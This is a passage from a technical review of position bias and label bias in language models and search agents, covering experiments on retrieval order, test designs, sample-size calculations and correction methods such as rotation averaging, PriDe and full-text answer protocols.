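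*MAIN-RAG* (2025) reports that the highest scores were substantially above the lowest over ten random shuffles of the retrieved documents. This range does not show that the model favours any position, and neither does the gap between the best and worst orders that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka searched for.

*Lost in the Evidence?* agrees with Cuconasu and colleagues that results from controlled experiments do not always carry over to real search results. With real retrieval, it found that the effects of order and the amount of text depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search, so it does not support a general rule that order is unimportant in practice. It also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to a narrow set of questions and the use of language models as judges.

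The figures from Cuconasu and colleagues fit this more conditional view. They tried Qwen with four search systems, two of which included a reranker, and used the same five orders each time:

| Search system | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words (BM25) | 51.0% | 51.3% | 0.3 points |
| Matching words, with reranker | 58.8% | 60.2% | 1.4 points |
| Matching meaning | 67.5% | 69.0% | 1.5 points |
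| Matching meaning, with reranker | 68.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 points |

The order of the documents mattered more when the search was better, probably because a weak search often finds nothing useful and the model then fails whatever the order. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that teams should not assume old results about order still hold after they improve their search system.

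### When the agent decides which pages to open

In all these experiments, the model received the text of the documents straight away. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) instead follows GPT-5.4 as it reads short extracts, or *snippets*, of search results and decides whether to answer, search again or open a page. The model answered 100 difficult questions whose search results tend to be contradictory or unhelpful, using each of three commercial search services (Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl) for every question.

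Each result was labelled with an identifier and a rank, and also had a title, an address and a snippet. The agent had to give a page's identifier to open it, so label bias could in principle affect which pages it opened. The final answer was a short fact with no label.

Accuracy was almost the same with all three services, but the evidence that the agent saw was not:

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
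|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with a snippet that supported the correct answer | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Correct answers to those questions | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of supporting snippets that ranked first | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The agent answered ten questions correctly with all three services, but 44 with at least one. So although the totals were similar, the questions it got right differed greatly between services. An average over different document orders can hide similar differences.

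The agent answered 8 of 16 questions correctly when Tavily's snippets supported the answer, and 8 of 16 when Firecrawl's did. Half of Tavily's supporting snippets ranked first, while Firecrawl's seldom did, so a large advantage for first-place snippets should have led to more correct answers with Tavily. But 16 questions per service are far too few to rule out a position bias, and the two services returned different snippets.

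Counting which pages the agent opened would not show which results it ignored either. With each service, it tried on only three questions to open a result whose snippet already supported the correct answer. It may have ignored the other such results, or it may have found their snippets sufficient and seen no need to open the pages.

Many of the snippets were misleading, like the hard distractors that Cuconasu and colleagues studied. Not counting repeated results, Tavily returned 54 snippets that contradicted the correct answer and 28 that supported it. Firecrawl returned 65 and 26, and Brave returned 63 and 79. One question was about the longest *continuous* border between two countries. Brave's first result supported Canada and the United States, while lower results included the word "continuous" and named Kazakhstan and Russia. The agent gave the first result's answer without opening a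 page.

This looks like position bias, but the agent might have made the same mistake if the misleading snippet had come last. In another case, the agent credited the singer Blake Shelton with nine wins as a coach on a television show, although he had only five in the period the question covered. One snippet listed those five wins, but others nearby repeated his lifetime total of nine, so the repetition could have misled the agent as easily as the order of the snippets.

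*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* cannot separate these causes because it did not randomize the order of the results. Each service ranked its own results, so a snippet's position changed together with its wording, its source and the snippets around it. Replaying the same searches with changed ranks would measure the effect of order, but the paper leaves that experiment to future work.

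## How to test for label bias and position bias separately

Published experiments seldom vary the order, the labels and the reply format independently, so their findings often fit more than one explanation. An evaluator can vary all three using the JSON output of an ordinary search tool. With some additions, the same experiment can show how much the model's choice depends on the content of the search results, and whether an apparent bias is only the model making sensible use of the search engine's ranking.

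### One experiment on a list of search results

Suppose an evaluator has several hundred queries with eight search results each, and asks the model which result it would open. Three things change between runs:

- **Order.** For each query, a program shuffles the results once and then applies cyclic rotation over eight runs.
- **Labels in the prompt.** The results carry no labels, the numbers 1 to 8 in order, or two-character codes such as K7 and R2. The codes come from a fixed set of eight, and the program reassigns them at random in every run.
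- **Form of the reply.** The model gives the title of its chosen result, its code or its number in the list.

Rotation keeps neighbours together, so without the first shuffle the search engine's top result would come immediately before its second result in seven of the eight runs. The set of codes stays fixed because a preference for K7 can be measured only if K7 appears often. Search tools often include fields that contain a rank, an index or a numbered identifier, and the evaluator has to delete these for the version without labels.

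The table shows all nine combinations of label and reply, with invented figures for the share of choices that go to the first result. Without bias, each share would be 12.5%.

| Labels in the prompt | Reply with title | Reply with code | Reply with list number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Impossible | 21% |
| Numbers 1 to 8 in order | 15% | Impossible | 21% |
| Random codes | 15% | 15% | 21% |

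Two combinations are impossible because the model cannot reply with a code if the prompt contains none. The other seven allow these comparisons:

- **Position bias.** With no labels and a title as the reply, a steady preference for certain places can only come from position. As in the tool experiment, the rotation cancels out any preference for a certain title.
- **The effect of reading numbers.** Compare the numbered list with the unlabelled one when the model replies with a title both times.
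- **The effect of writing a number.** Compare number replies with title replies when the list has no labels.
- **Label bias.** With random codes and code replies, count how often the model chooses each code. The codes move independently of the places, so the same runs also give a separate measure of position bias.

The invented figures would mean that the model slightly prefers the first place and has a stronger tendency to write "1". The numbered list with number replies could not have separated the two biases. To study numbers as labels, an evaluator can print them out of order, much as Lin and colleagues did by reversing them, and have the model copy the printed number.

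Counting errors can also make number replies differ from title replies. A model may select the fifth result but write "4". To check for this, the evaluator can give the model a title and ask for its number in the list. If the model often gets this wrong, its number replies are a poor record of its choices.

The closest published precedent for this design is Seo's image-judge experiment, which replaced letters with codes in one test and shortened the reply in another. Seo never made both changes in the same test, so the experiment could have missed an effect that appears only when they are combined. Seo also recorded which image the judge chose as well as the label it gave, which is essential when labels and positions change in every run.

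A failure to keep track of the items probably explains a strange result in *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025), which removed the labels from exam questions, shuffled the options, or did both. For Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, either change alone lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, but the two together lowered it from 67.6% to 23.8%. With both changes, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 25.5%. The models also seemed to choose all four positions almost equally often.

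The low scores that Jeong and colleagues took to be the models' true ability without the help of bias more likely came from a scoring program that no longer matched replies to the right options. Such a fault would produce both chance accuracy and an even spread. Their explanation is hard to believe because no preference for a letter or place could produce a score of 85% when the correct answers are spread over four places. To catch such faults, every version of an experiment should include some queries with one obviously correct result. If accuracy on these drops to chance, the even spread is not evidence for or against bias.

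### Moving the correct result through every place

When one result is clearly correct, the answer-moving test can separate the influence of content from a preference for certain positions. Ovcharov derived a simple estimate from this test in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*.

Suppose a model ignores what the options say and chooses place j with probability qⱼ. If the correct answer is in place j, the model is right exactly when it happens to choose that place, so

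P(correct | correct answer in place j) = qⱼ

The model always chooses one of the n places, so the probabilities add up to one:

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = 1

The accuracies for the n places must therefore also add up to one, however strong the preference is. A model that always chooses the last of four options scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the sum is clearly above one, the content of the options must have influenced the choice. Dividing the sum by n gives an average accuracy that a preference for certain places cannot raise.

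Ovcharov applied this to 400 of the Ukrainian exam questions, with the question hidden and the correct answer in each of the four places in turn:

| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy | 95% interval | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9–30.4% | 18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5–38.9% | 52.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1–54.2% | 8.5 points |

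Nova Pro's result is consistent with pure guessing, since its interval includes 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. Either figure alone would be misleading, but the sum shows that the model identified some correct answers. GPT-5.6 identified far more and showed little position bias.

A simple model makes the sums easier to interpret. If a model recognises the correct answer to a share k of the questions and otherwise follows its preference for places, its accuracy in place j is k + (1 − k)qⱼ. The accuracies then add up to 1 + (n − 1)k, which gives

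k = (sum − 1) / (n − 1)

By this estimate, Nova Pro recognised the answer to 3% of the questions, Sonnet to 14% and GPT-5.6 to 34%. These figures are rough because the estimate assumes that a model either knows an answer or doesn't, while real knowledge can be partial.

The sum measures the influence of content, while the position gap measures how uneven the preference is. A sum of one does not strictly prove that a model ignored the content, because the effect of attractive wrong options can cancel out the effect of correct ones. A sum below one would mean that the wrong options had the stronger effect. Ovcharov's gap also can't separate label bias from position bias. With eight search results and random codes, the same method would give eight accuracies that depend on position alone, and random guessing would average 12.5% accuracy.

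A version of the test that uses only one order takes less compute. For each place, the evaluator multiplies the share of the model's choices by the share of correct answers there, then adds the products to get the score expected from the model's preferences alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, chose A for 92% of the exam questions, and A was correct for 29% of them. Its expected score was 28.7%, so its actual score of 29.2% is not evidence of knowledge, even though it is well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

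### Swapping two results

If neither of two results is correct, the evaluator can show the pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026) did this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using data from models that had chosen between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. A choice depended on content if the model picked the same text in both orders, and on order if it picked the same position both times. In 27 sets of runs with older models, between 8% and 84% of the choices depended on order, with a median of 40%.

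These shares include random changes as well as position bias. If a model's choice changes at random between two runs, it will have chosen either the first position twice or the second position twice. Random changes should produce both patterns about equally often, while a steady preference for one position produces one pattern more than the other. An evaluator should therefore report the two patterns separately.

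*BayesJudge* (2026) puts the argument mathematically. Suppose the log-odds of a model choosing text A are θ + β when A comes first and θ − β when it comes second, where θ is the model's preference for A and β is its position bias. One order isn't enough to separate θ from β. With both orders, θ is the average of the two log-odds and β is half the difference between them. If a model chooses A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so θ is 0.90 and β is 0.49. Without position bias, the model would choose A about 71% of the time.

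This calculation assumes that β is the same for every pair, which may be false. In two studies in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), one model judged pairs of texts in both orders. It changed its choice at almost the same rate in each study (8.8% and 8.5%), but it favoured the second text in one study and showed little preference for either position in the other. The developer had reported a preference for the first option. A position bias measured on one kind of question may therefore not apply to another.

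### Tests without a right answer

The most sensitive test for position bias uses identical items, like the two identical tool listings described earlier. If a model chooses among eight identical results, it should pick each position 12.5% of the time, and any departure from that rate shows position bias. A content-free prompt works similarly. Jeong and colleagues gave each of eight models from 2023 and 2024 a thousand prompts such as "You must choose one. If you had to pick, which would it be?", with random letters as the options. They then counted how often each model chose each position.

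With four options, the GPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often chose the first, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose the last. With five options, GPT-3.5-turbo switched to choosing from the end of the list. A content-free test should therefore have the same number of options as the real task.

Jeong and colleagues then used these preferences to decide where to put the correct answers in a real exam. If a model chose place i with probability pᵢ, they put the correct answer there with a probability proportional to 1/pᵢ. A model that followed only its preferences would then be right with probability

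n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

They call this the *lucky rate*. For preferences of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 4 / (2.5 + 3.3 + 5 + 10), or about 19%. It cannot exceed 1/n, the rate for an unbiased guesser.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lucky rate with four options was 0.4%. The formula gives a value this low only if there was at least one place that the model chose in at most 0.4% of the content-free prompts. Taken literally, this would mean the model hardly ever opens the result in that place.

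The effect on real questions is usually much smaller. When Jeong and colleagues put every correct answer in the position each model chose least often on the exam, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 3.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 6.1 for Llama 3 8B and 13.7 for Claude 3 Haiku. The comparison with Sonnet is indirect because these are different models, but none of the four came close to ignoring a correct answer because of its position.

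Tests without a right answer can exaggerate a bias for two reasons. First, position matters most in close choices, as in the shopping experiment. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that position mainly affected choices between two options of nearly equal value. The average measured effect therefore depends on how many close choices a test contains, and a test with identical items contains only close choices. Second, taking the first of several identical results is a harmless way to settle a tie, and a person who does so might still read a real list carefully.

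However, the exaggeration is not universal. Seo divided the image requests into three groups by how much the human ratings of the images differed. Changing the order changed the small judge's choice for 62.8% of the requests in the group with the smallest differences and 53.6% in the group with the largest. A weak judge's choice may therefore depend on the order even when the difference is obvious to people.

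Tests with identical items can therefore reveal a bias, but estimating how often it changes a real choice requires items that differ as much as they do in normal use. It also helps to allow "no preference" as a reply in some runs, because *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices cannot show how often a judge considers two items equal.

### When following the order makes sense

Bito and colleagues argue that a model should ignore the order of films it might recommend, because the candidates are an unordered set. Search engines, however, are designed to put the most relevant results first, so a model that cannot tell which of two pages is better has good reason to choose the higher-ranked one. Shuffling the results in an experiment makes their order uninformative, and if the model isn't told about the shuffle, its reliance on the ranking will look like bias.

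*InsertRank* (2025) shows how much information document order can carry. Gemini 2.0 Flash reranked documents from BRIGHT, a search benchmark whose queries require reasoning, and scored 33.4 out of 100 when the documents arrived in order of their BM25 scores and 28.5 when they arrived in random order. Adding the BM25 scores to the shuffled documents raised the score to 32.2, so much of the loss seems to have come from missing information about relevance. On R2MED, a medical benchmark, shuffling did no harm (48.0 before and 48.8 after) and adding the BM25 scores to the shuffled documents lowered the score to 44.5, so the value of the original order has to be measured for each kind of search.

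A test of a search agent should therefore also vary the order of the results (random or by relevance) and how the prompt describes that order (ranked or shuffled). When the order is random and the prompt describes it as shuffled, a preference for the first result is position bias. If the preference grows when the prompt describes the same random lists as ranked, the increase measures the model's trust in a ranking. Many real tools return results without describing their order, so a third version of the prompt with no description is worth including. A preference for the first result in that version may be a mixture of position bias and trust.

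Testing an agent with results in relevance order shows how it behaves in normal use, but this test can't detect position bias by itself, because the first result is often also the best. A program that always opens the first result is a good baseline. If the agent chooses no better than this program, reading the results hasn't improved its choices. If it chooses better with relevance order than with random order, its reliance on position may be helping.

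In one version of the songs experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, the agents saw songs sorted by how many other agents had recommended them, so position and popularity could both explain why choices gathered at the top. The researchers warn that the position bias they measured with random order may not apply to this version, because seeing the recommendation counts could itself make a model favour the top of the list. They add that even a small bias could matter when agents influence one another, since an early lead for whichever song happened to be on top can grow.

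Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, come closest to a controlled test of real search behaviour. They invented questions such as who directed a fictional symposium, and a search tool returned three short entries. One supported the correct name, one supported a wrong name and one was irrelevant. They varied only which of the two names came first. The agent could make three calls to search or open documents before it had to answer.

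Putting the wrong name first made the agents more likely to adopt it. The ten models dated from 2025 and 2026, and for nine of them the increase was between 7.6 and 66.0 percentage points. It was 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5. When the models instead received the full text of all the evidence at once, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. That comparison is imperfect because the models with the full text did not have to search and the remaining documents were in a different order each time.

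The swap proves that order influenced the agents, but not that they were unreasonable. The two documents contradicted each other, and the tool's description didn't rule out that the better match came first. Telling some of the agents that the order was random would have helped to separate trust in the ranking from position bias.

Xiao and Yu also recorded which documents the agents opened, which revealed different kinds of error. When the wrong name came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted it in the 58 trials in which it opened the document with the correct name, but adopted it in 43% of the trials in which it didn't open that document. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong name in 66% of trials even after opening the correct document. Encouraging an agent to open more results might therefore help Claude Opus 5 but probably not MiniMax M2.5.

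### How many choices are enough

Small biases take many trials to detect. Suppose a model chooses the first of eight results 15% of the time instead of 12.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85))² / (0.15 − 0.125)² ≈ 1,440

independent choices. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired 80%. Larger biases need far fewer:

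| True share of choices for the first result | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1,440 |
| 17.5% | 375 |
| 20% | 173 |
| 30% | 35 |

Comparing two versions of the prompt takes more choices than testing one. If the first result gets 12.5% of the choices when the model replies with a title and 15% when it replies with a number, detecting the difference takes about 2,980 independent choices per version. Using the same queries in both versions can reduce this number. An evaluator should also decide in advance which position to test, because with eight positions, one will quite often look unusual by chance.

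It is tempting to reach 1,440 by running 180 queries in eight orders each, but eight choices from the same results are not independent. *GYROval* gives the standard correction from survey research, the *design effect*:

1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per query and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1 and m is 8, the design effect is 1.7. The evaluator then needs 2,448 runs, or 306 queries in eight orders each.

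With a full rotation, ρ can also be negative. A model that always chooses the same result, wherever it is, chooses the first place exactly once per query, so its first-place share does not vary. The evaluator has to estimate the uncertainty from the data, for example by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole queries and recalculating the result. Seo did this 10,000 times, keeping the three orders of each query together.

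Żatuchin's analysis of whether models prefer text they wrote themselves shows how treating choices as independent can mislead. Counting more than 20,000 choices individually suggested a highly significant preference, with an estimate 3.9 times its standard error. But the results for different pairs of writer and judge varied about four times as much as they would have if the choices had been independent. A test that accounted for this found no significant preference (p = 0.14).

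Testing more models on the same queries does not solve the problem either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) treats each set of items as the independent unit and tests every judge separately, because judges given the same sets share the same sampling error. Ovcharov found this shared error in the exam data. The models' scores on a sample of 400 questions differed by an average of one point from their scores on all 8,128, and they shifted in the same direction.

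### Repeated prompts

Repeating the same prompt is a poor way to enlarge a sample. Most evaluators set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. At that setting in Ovcharov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 8,128 questions the same way in both runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed only 1.6% of its answers, so the second run added almost no information about bias. Repeated answers differ more at higher temperatures, but they still concern the same items. In a calculation that *GYROval* cites, raising the number of repeats from 1 to 20 increased a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

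Some repeats of identical requests are still necessary, because they show how often the answer changes by chance. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the model chose a different winner in 1.4% of 493 repeated requests, compared with almost 9% when the order changed, so chance can't explain most of the changes in winner after reordering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, made the same comparison with ten recent models. The models rated 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, which ran either from "very negative" to "very positive" or the other way. (The reversal changed both the order of the categories and their numbers, so it could not separate the two biases.) These are some of the results at a temperature of 0.7:

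| Model | Changed rating, same prompt | Changed rating, reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% |

The reversal caused significantly more changes than repetition in six of the ten models. Wang and colleagues checked this with McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no outcomes for the same items. DeepSeek V4 Pro was not one of the six, and its 21% change rate would have looked like strong sensitivity to the scale if they had not also repeated the original prompt.

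They also assumed that at temperature 0 every change in the answers must come from the prompt. This is nearly true, but when Ovcharov ran the same two Claude models on another company's servers, 5 to 7% of the answers changed, although the overall scores hardly did. All versions of an experiment should therefore run on the same service and in the same period.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

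Missing replies can hide a bias or create one. In Xiao and Yu's test, GLM-5 declined to choose between the two names in 89% of trials, while Claude Opus 5 declined in 3%. GLM-5's small increase of 7.6 points therefore doesn't show that it handled order well, because it seldom chose a name. For Claude Fable 5, so many replies were missing that even the direction of the effect was uncertain.

The number of invalid replies can also change from run to run. Żatuchin reports three runs in which GPT-3.5 chose between the same film summaries. It gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid replies, and the share of its valid choices that went to the model-written summary rose from 54% to 66% to 70%.

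Some missing replies are the evaluator's fault. DeepSeek R1 gave no readable answer to 13.1% of Ovcharov's requests with a limit of 2,048 output tokens, but to only 1.9% in a later run with a limit of 4,096. Most of the empty replies from another model, Pixtral Large, occurred because a service had rejected the request. Ovcharov's program also misread replies that had a remark in brackets between the word "answer" and the letter, taking the letter at the start of the reply instead. With numbered search results, a similar mistake could make a model appear to prefer "1" when it begins its explanation with a numbered point.

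Seo's rules avoid most of these problems. The evaluator may retry once with the same prompt after a technical failure, but records an unreadable reply as no choice instead of repeating the request until the model complies. The evaluator can then calculate how much the unreadable replies could change the measured shares. If 210 of 1,400 readable replies choose the first result, its share is 15.0%. With another 40 unreadable replies, the true share could be between 14.6% and 17.4%, depending on what the model would have chosen.

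### What to report

- The full prompt, including the labels, the form of the reply and anything it says about how the results are ordered.
- The exact model, the service, the dates, the temperature and the reasoning setting, which affected most of the position gaps in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*.
- The number of queries, orders per query and repeats.
- The share of choices for every place and every label, not only a summary such as RStd or the total variation distance, with intervals that treat the query as the unit.
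- How often the choice changed with the order, next to how often it changed when the same prompt ran twice.
- The quality of the chosen results in random order and in relevance order.
- Refusals, unreadable replies and technical failures, separately for each version of the prompt.

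## How to correct for the two biases

The choice of correction depends mainly on the evaluator's access to the model. Some methods need only the model's text replies, others need its output probabilities, and the most thorough ones change the model itself. Telling a model to ignore position is easy, but it had little effect in the shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues.

### Averaging over several orders

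The most general method is to ask the same question several times with the items in different orders and combine the answers. With access to probabilities, the corrected probability of an option over m orders is

P(option) = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ) / m

where Pₖ is the probability of whichever letter marks that option in order k. If every option has each letter and each place equally often, a preference for a letter or a place helps them all about equally.

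Four options have 24 possible orders and eight search results have 40,320, so using every order is rarely practical. Cyclic rotation needs only as many prompts as there are items. Zheng and colleagues also tried other sets of orders that give every option each letter once, and these worked about as well. Rotation doesn't remove the effect of an item's neighbours, because most items keep the same neighbours from one prompt to the next.

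Averaging over rotations lowered the mean RStd of the 20 models on MMLU from 12.4 to 3.7 and raised accuracy by 4.9 points on average. The remaining 3.7 can't come from a preference for a letter, because the averaged answer is the same whichever rotation the benchmark started with. It may arise because the questions whose answer is A are easier or harder than the others. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from combining four attempts, which cancels random errors as well as bias.

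If the model's probabilities aren't available, the evaluator can count the model's choices, but this loses information. For example, if each of eight results is listed first once, a model that always opens the first result will choose each result once. This tie reveals the bias but doesn't produce a winner.

Averaging and voting both work on an unlabelled list, provided the program records which item the model chose, not just the number it wrote. Both need more computation as the list gets longer. To reduce this, the program can start with two orders and add more only when the two choices differ. The second order should rotate the list by about half its length, because reversing a list with an odd number of items leaves the middle item in the same place. Splitting a long list into small groups, as Lin and colleagues did, shortens each prompt, but the same biases can still affect the choice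 within each group.

### What a single random order achieves

The most common precaution is to shuffle the list once before each choice, which requires no extra model calls. Over many choices, this spreads the bias evenly across the items, but each individual choice is still as biased as before.

In the shopping experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured the first of eight products. If every customer got a new random order, eight identical products would each get 12.5% of sales in the long run, which is fair to the sellers. But for any one customer, the product listed first would still have a 30% chance of being chosen.

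The accuracy of llama-30B on MMLU depended heavily on where the correct answers were placed among the options. Shuffling the options would prevent the model from gaining or losing from a lopsided answer key, and would give a score near the average of its four results, about 53%. The model would still get questions wrong when its preference outweighed its knowledge. Averaging over rotations of the options corrected some of those errors and raised the score to 57.2%.

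*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods for different purposes. It compares small models trained in different ways, partly by their choices in moral dilemmas with two options. It shuffles the options to control for position bias, which suits a comparison of averages over many dilemmas. The paper also includes a new four-option test of whether models follow a set of written principles, in which each question needed one defensible answer. To check this, a judge model was given the principles and answered each question with the options in three rotations. A question passed only if the judge chose the same option each time, and between 98% and 100% of the questions did. With only three rotations, each option was never tested in one of the four positions.

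For a search agent, shuffling has another drawback because it discards the search engine's ranking. In *InsertRank*, keeping the original order raised the score by about five points on one benchmark. When several items are equally suitable, as in the tool experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues, a program can make the final choice at random so that the model's preference among them doesn't affect it.

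### PriDe: dividing out the preference for a letter

Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe to get most of the benefit of rotation with a fraction of the computation. It measures a model's preference for each letter on a small sample of questions, then removes that preference from the model's answers to the rest. It doesn't require the correct answers.

The method assumes that the observed probability of a letter is the product of two independent parts. One is the model's *prior*, its preference for the letter regardless of content. The other is its real belief in the option beside that letter:

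P_observed(letter) = P_prior(letter) × P_belief(option) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P_observed(letter) = log P_prior(letter) + log P_belief(option) − log Z

Now add up this equation for one letter, say A, over all n rotations. The letter A stands beside every option exactly once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for A as for B, C or D. The Z terms also have the same total for every letter. Any remaining difference between the letters must come from the prior, which is therefore proportional to the geometric mean of the observed probabilities:

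P_prior(letter) ∝ (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

The corrected probability of each option is its letter's observed probability divided by that letter's prior, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to say whether Jupiter or Saturn is larger, and it favours A in both orders:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter is A, Saturn is B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Saturn is A, Jupiter is B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
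| Geometric mean | 0.648 | 0.346 |
| Prior, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.652 | 0.348 |

In the first order, Jupiter gets 0.7 / 0.652 = 1.074 and Saturn gets 0.3 / 0.348 = 0.862, so Jupiter's corrected probability is 1.074 / (1.074 + 0.862) = 0.555. In the second order, Jupiter gets 0.4 / 0.348 = 1.149 and Saturn gets 0.6 / 0.652 = 0.920, so Jupiter's corrected probability is again 0.555. Plain averaging gives almost the same result, (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. A vote would have tied, because the model's most probable answer was A both times, which was Jupiter in the first order and Saturn in the second.

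With two options, the corrected probabilities always agree exactly between the two orders, because two measurements determine two unknowns, the prior and the belief. This agreement is therefore not evidence for the method. With four options, the corrected probabilities can differ between rotations, and large differences would show that the assumption is wrong.

The saving comes from using the average prior of the sample for all the other questions. If 5% of the questions go through four rotations and the rest need one prompt each, the cost is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 prompts per question. These are some of the results on MMLU for models from 2023, with RStd first and accuracy second:

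| Model | No correction | Four rotations | PriDe with a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 8.5, 53.1% | 3.2, 57.2% | 3.6, 54.0% |
| llama-65B | 8.3, 56.9% | 3.1, 61.8% | 1.9, 58.5% |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1, 64.0% | 2.5, 66.6% | 5.7, 64.3% |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 12.8, 59.4% | 2.5, 62.1% | 9.0, 60.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5, 67.2% | 1.1, 69.8% | 2.8, 68.0% |

PriDe made the answers of most models more even, but it left most of the bias of llama-2-chat-70B in place and made llama-2-70B slightly less even than before. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, about a quarter of the gain from rotation. For llama-30B, PriDe changed 11.8% of the answers, and the corrections only slightly outnumbered the new mistakes. Rotation changed 24.6% of the answers, and its corrections outnumbered its new mistakes by a much wider margin.

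In an ordinary exam question, A is always first, so the prior contains both label bias and position bias. PriDe removes them together without showing how large each one is.

Its main weakness is that it assumes the prior does not depend on what the options say or how they are ordered. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one group of subjects worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. But in later results, GPT-5.4-nano favoured the first of two identical tools and the second position when the weaker tool came with praise, so correcting for the preference for the first position would have made the bias towards the second worse. Qwen3-32B had a large position gap only in Arabic, so its prior would have to be estimated separately for each language.

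PriDe also needs the probabilities of the letters. Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers for gpt-3.5-turbo, which did not provide them. PriDe probably helps little when a model reasons at length before answering. By the time such a model writes its letter, it has usually settled on an option, so the letter's probability is close to 1 and dividing by the prior doesn't change the answer.

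Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe only on letters, but an evaluator could also apply it to the numbers a model gives in reply to an unlabelled list. If the model replied with titles instead, the same algebra would give a prior for each place in the list, provided the evaluator could score every title.

### Identical dashes and full-text answers

*ABCD*, by Nowak and colleagues, proposes a protocol that changes the question instead of correcting the answer. It puts the same dash before every option and requires the model to repeat its chosen option word for word. A program extracts the text after "the answer is", so the model can reason before it answers. A small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts have similar vectors, then finds the option closest to the reply. The reply can therefore be matched even if its wording differs slightly from the option's.

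The protocol needs only text replies and one prompt per question. In a timing test with Gemma 3 12B on CommonsenseQA, it took 3% longer than the standard format. For most models, the program found the answer in the expected place in over 95% of replies, but for two DeepSeek models it did so in only 73% and 84%. When the answer wasn't there, the program tried looser rules and, if those failed, used the last sentence of the reply.

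Asking a model to write out its chosen option means it no longer has to match its conclusion to a letter, which is one benefit of the method. In an example from the study, Gemma 3 12B reasoned correctly about a science question but gave the wrong letter, and it answered correctly when it had to write out the option.

Nowak and colleagues designed the protocol using NonsenseQA, their set of random-word questions. Some models scored over 95% in the standard format, but those scores depended on the pattern in the worked examples. The models scored about 25% when the answers were in their original random order. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-20b openly referred to the example answers, while Qwen3-8B used the pattern without mentioning it. The new format lowered the models' median scores by 12.5 points (Ministral 3) to 52 points (Nemotron 3 Nano).

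The protocol removes the labels from the prompt and the reply, which removes any label bias. It doesn't change the order of the options, so position bias can remain. Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b still scored well above chance on NonsenseQA whichever position held the correct answer, and the average variance on the ten-option MMLU-Pro hardly changed. An evaluator who uses worked examples should also spread the correct answers in those examples across all the positions.

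Variance in accuracy can also fall while individual answers become less stable. On most benchmarks, the models chose the same option across different orders less often in the new format. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to the copying, which can make a model reliably right for the wrong reason. Their explanation fits the results on GPQA, where the worked examples stayed the same and ten of the 13 models became more consistent.

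Matching by similarity is risky when the options are nearly identical. In one MMLU question, two of the options are "S=0, R=1" and "S=1, R=0", which an embedding model may barely distinguish. The choice of embedding model made little difference on CommonsenseQA, but most of its options are short and easy to tell apart. A program should therefore look for an exact match first.

The protocol suits unlabelled search results well, because the model only has to reply with a title. If two pages have the same title, it can give the web address instead. Combining this reply format with several rotations of the order deals with both biases without using the model's probabilities.

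### Correcting a ranking with empty passages

Voting can be adapted to rankings too. In *permutation self-consistency*, a model ranks several shuffled copies of a list, and a program finds the ranking that disagrees least with the model's rankings overall. This works with text replies and on lists without numbers, but it typically takes 10 or 20 full rankings.

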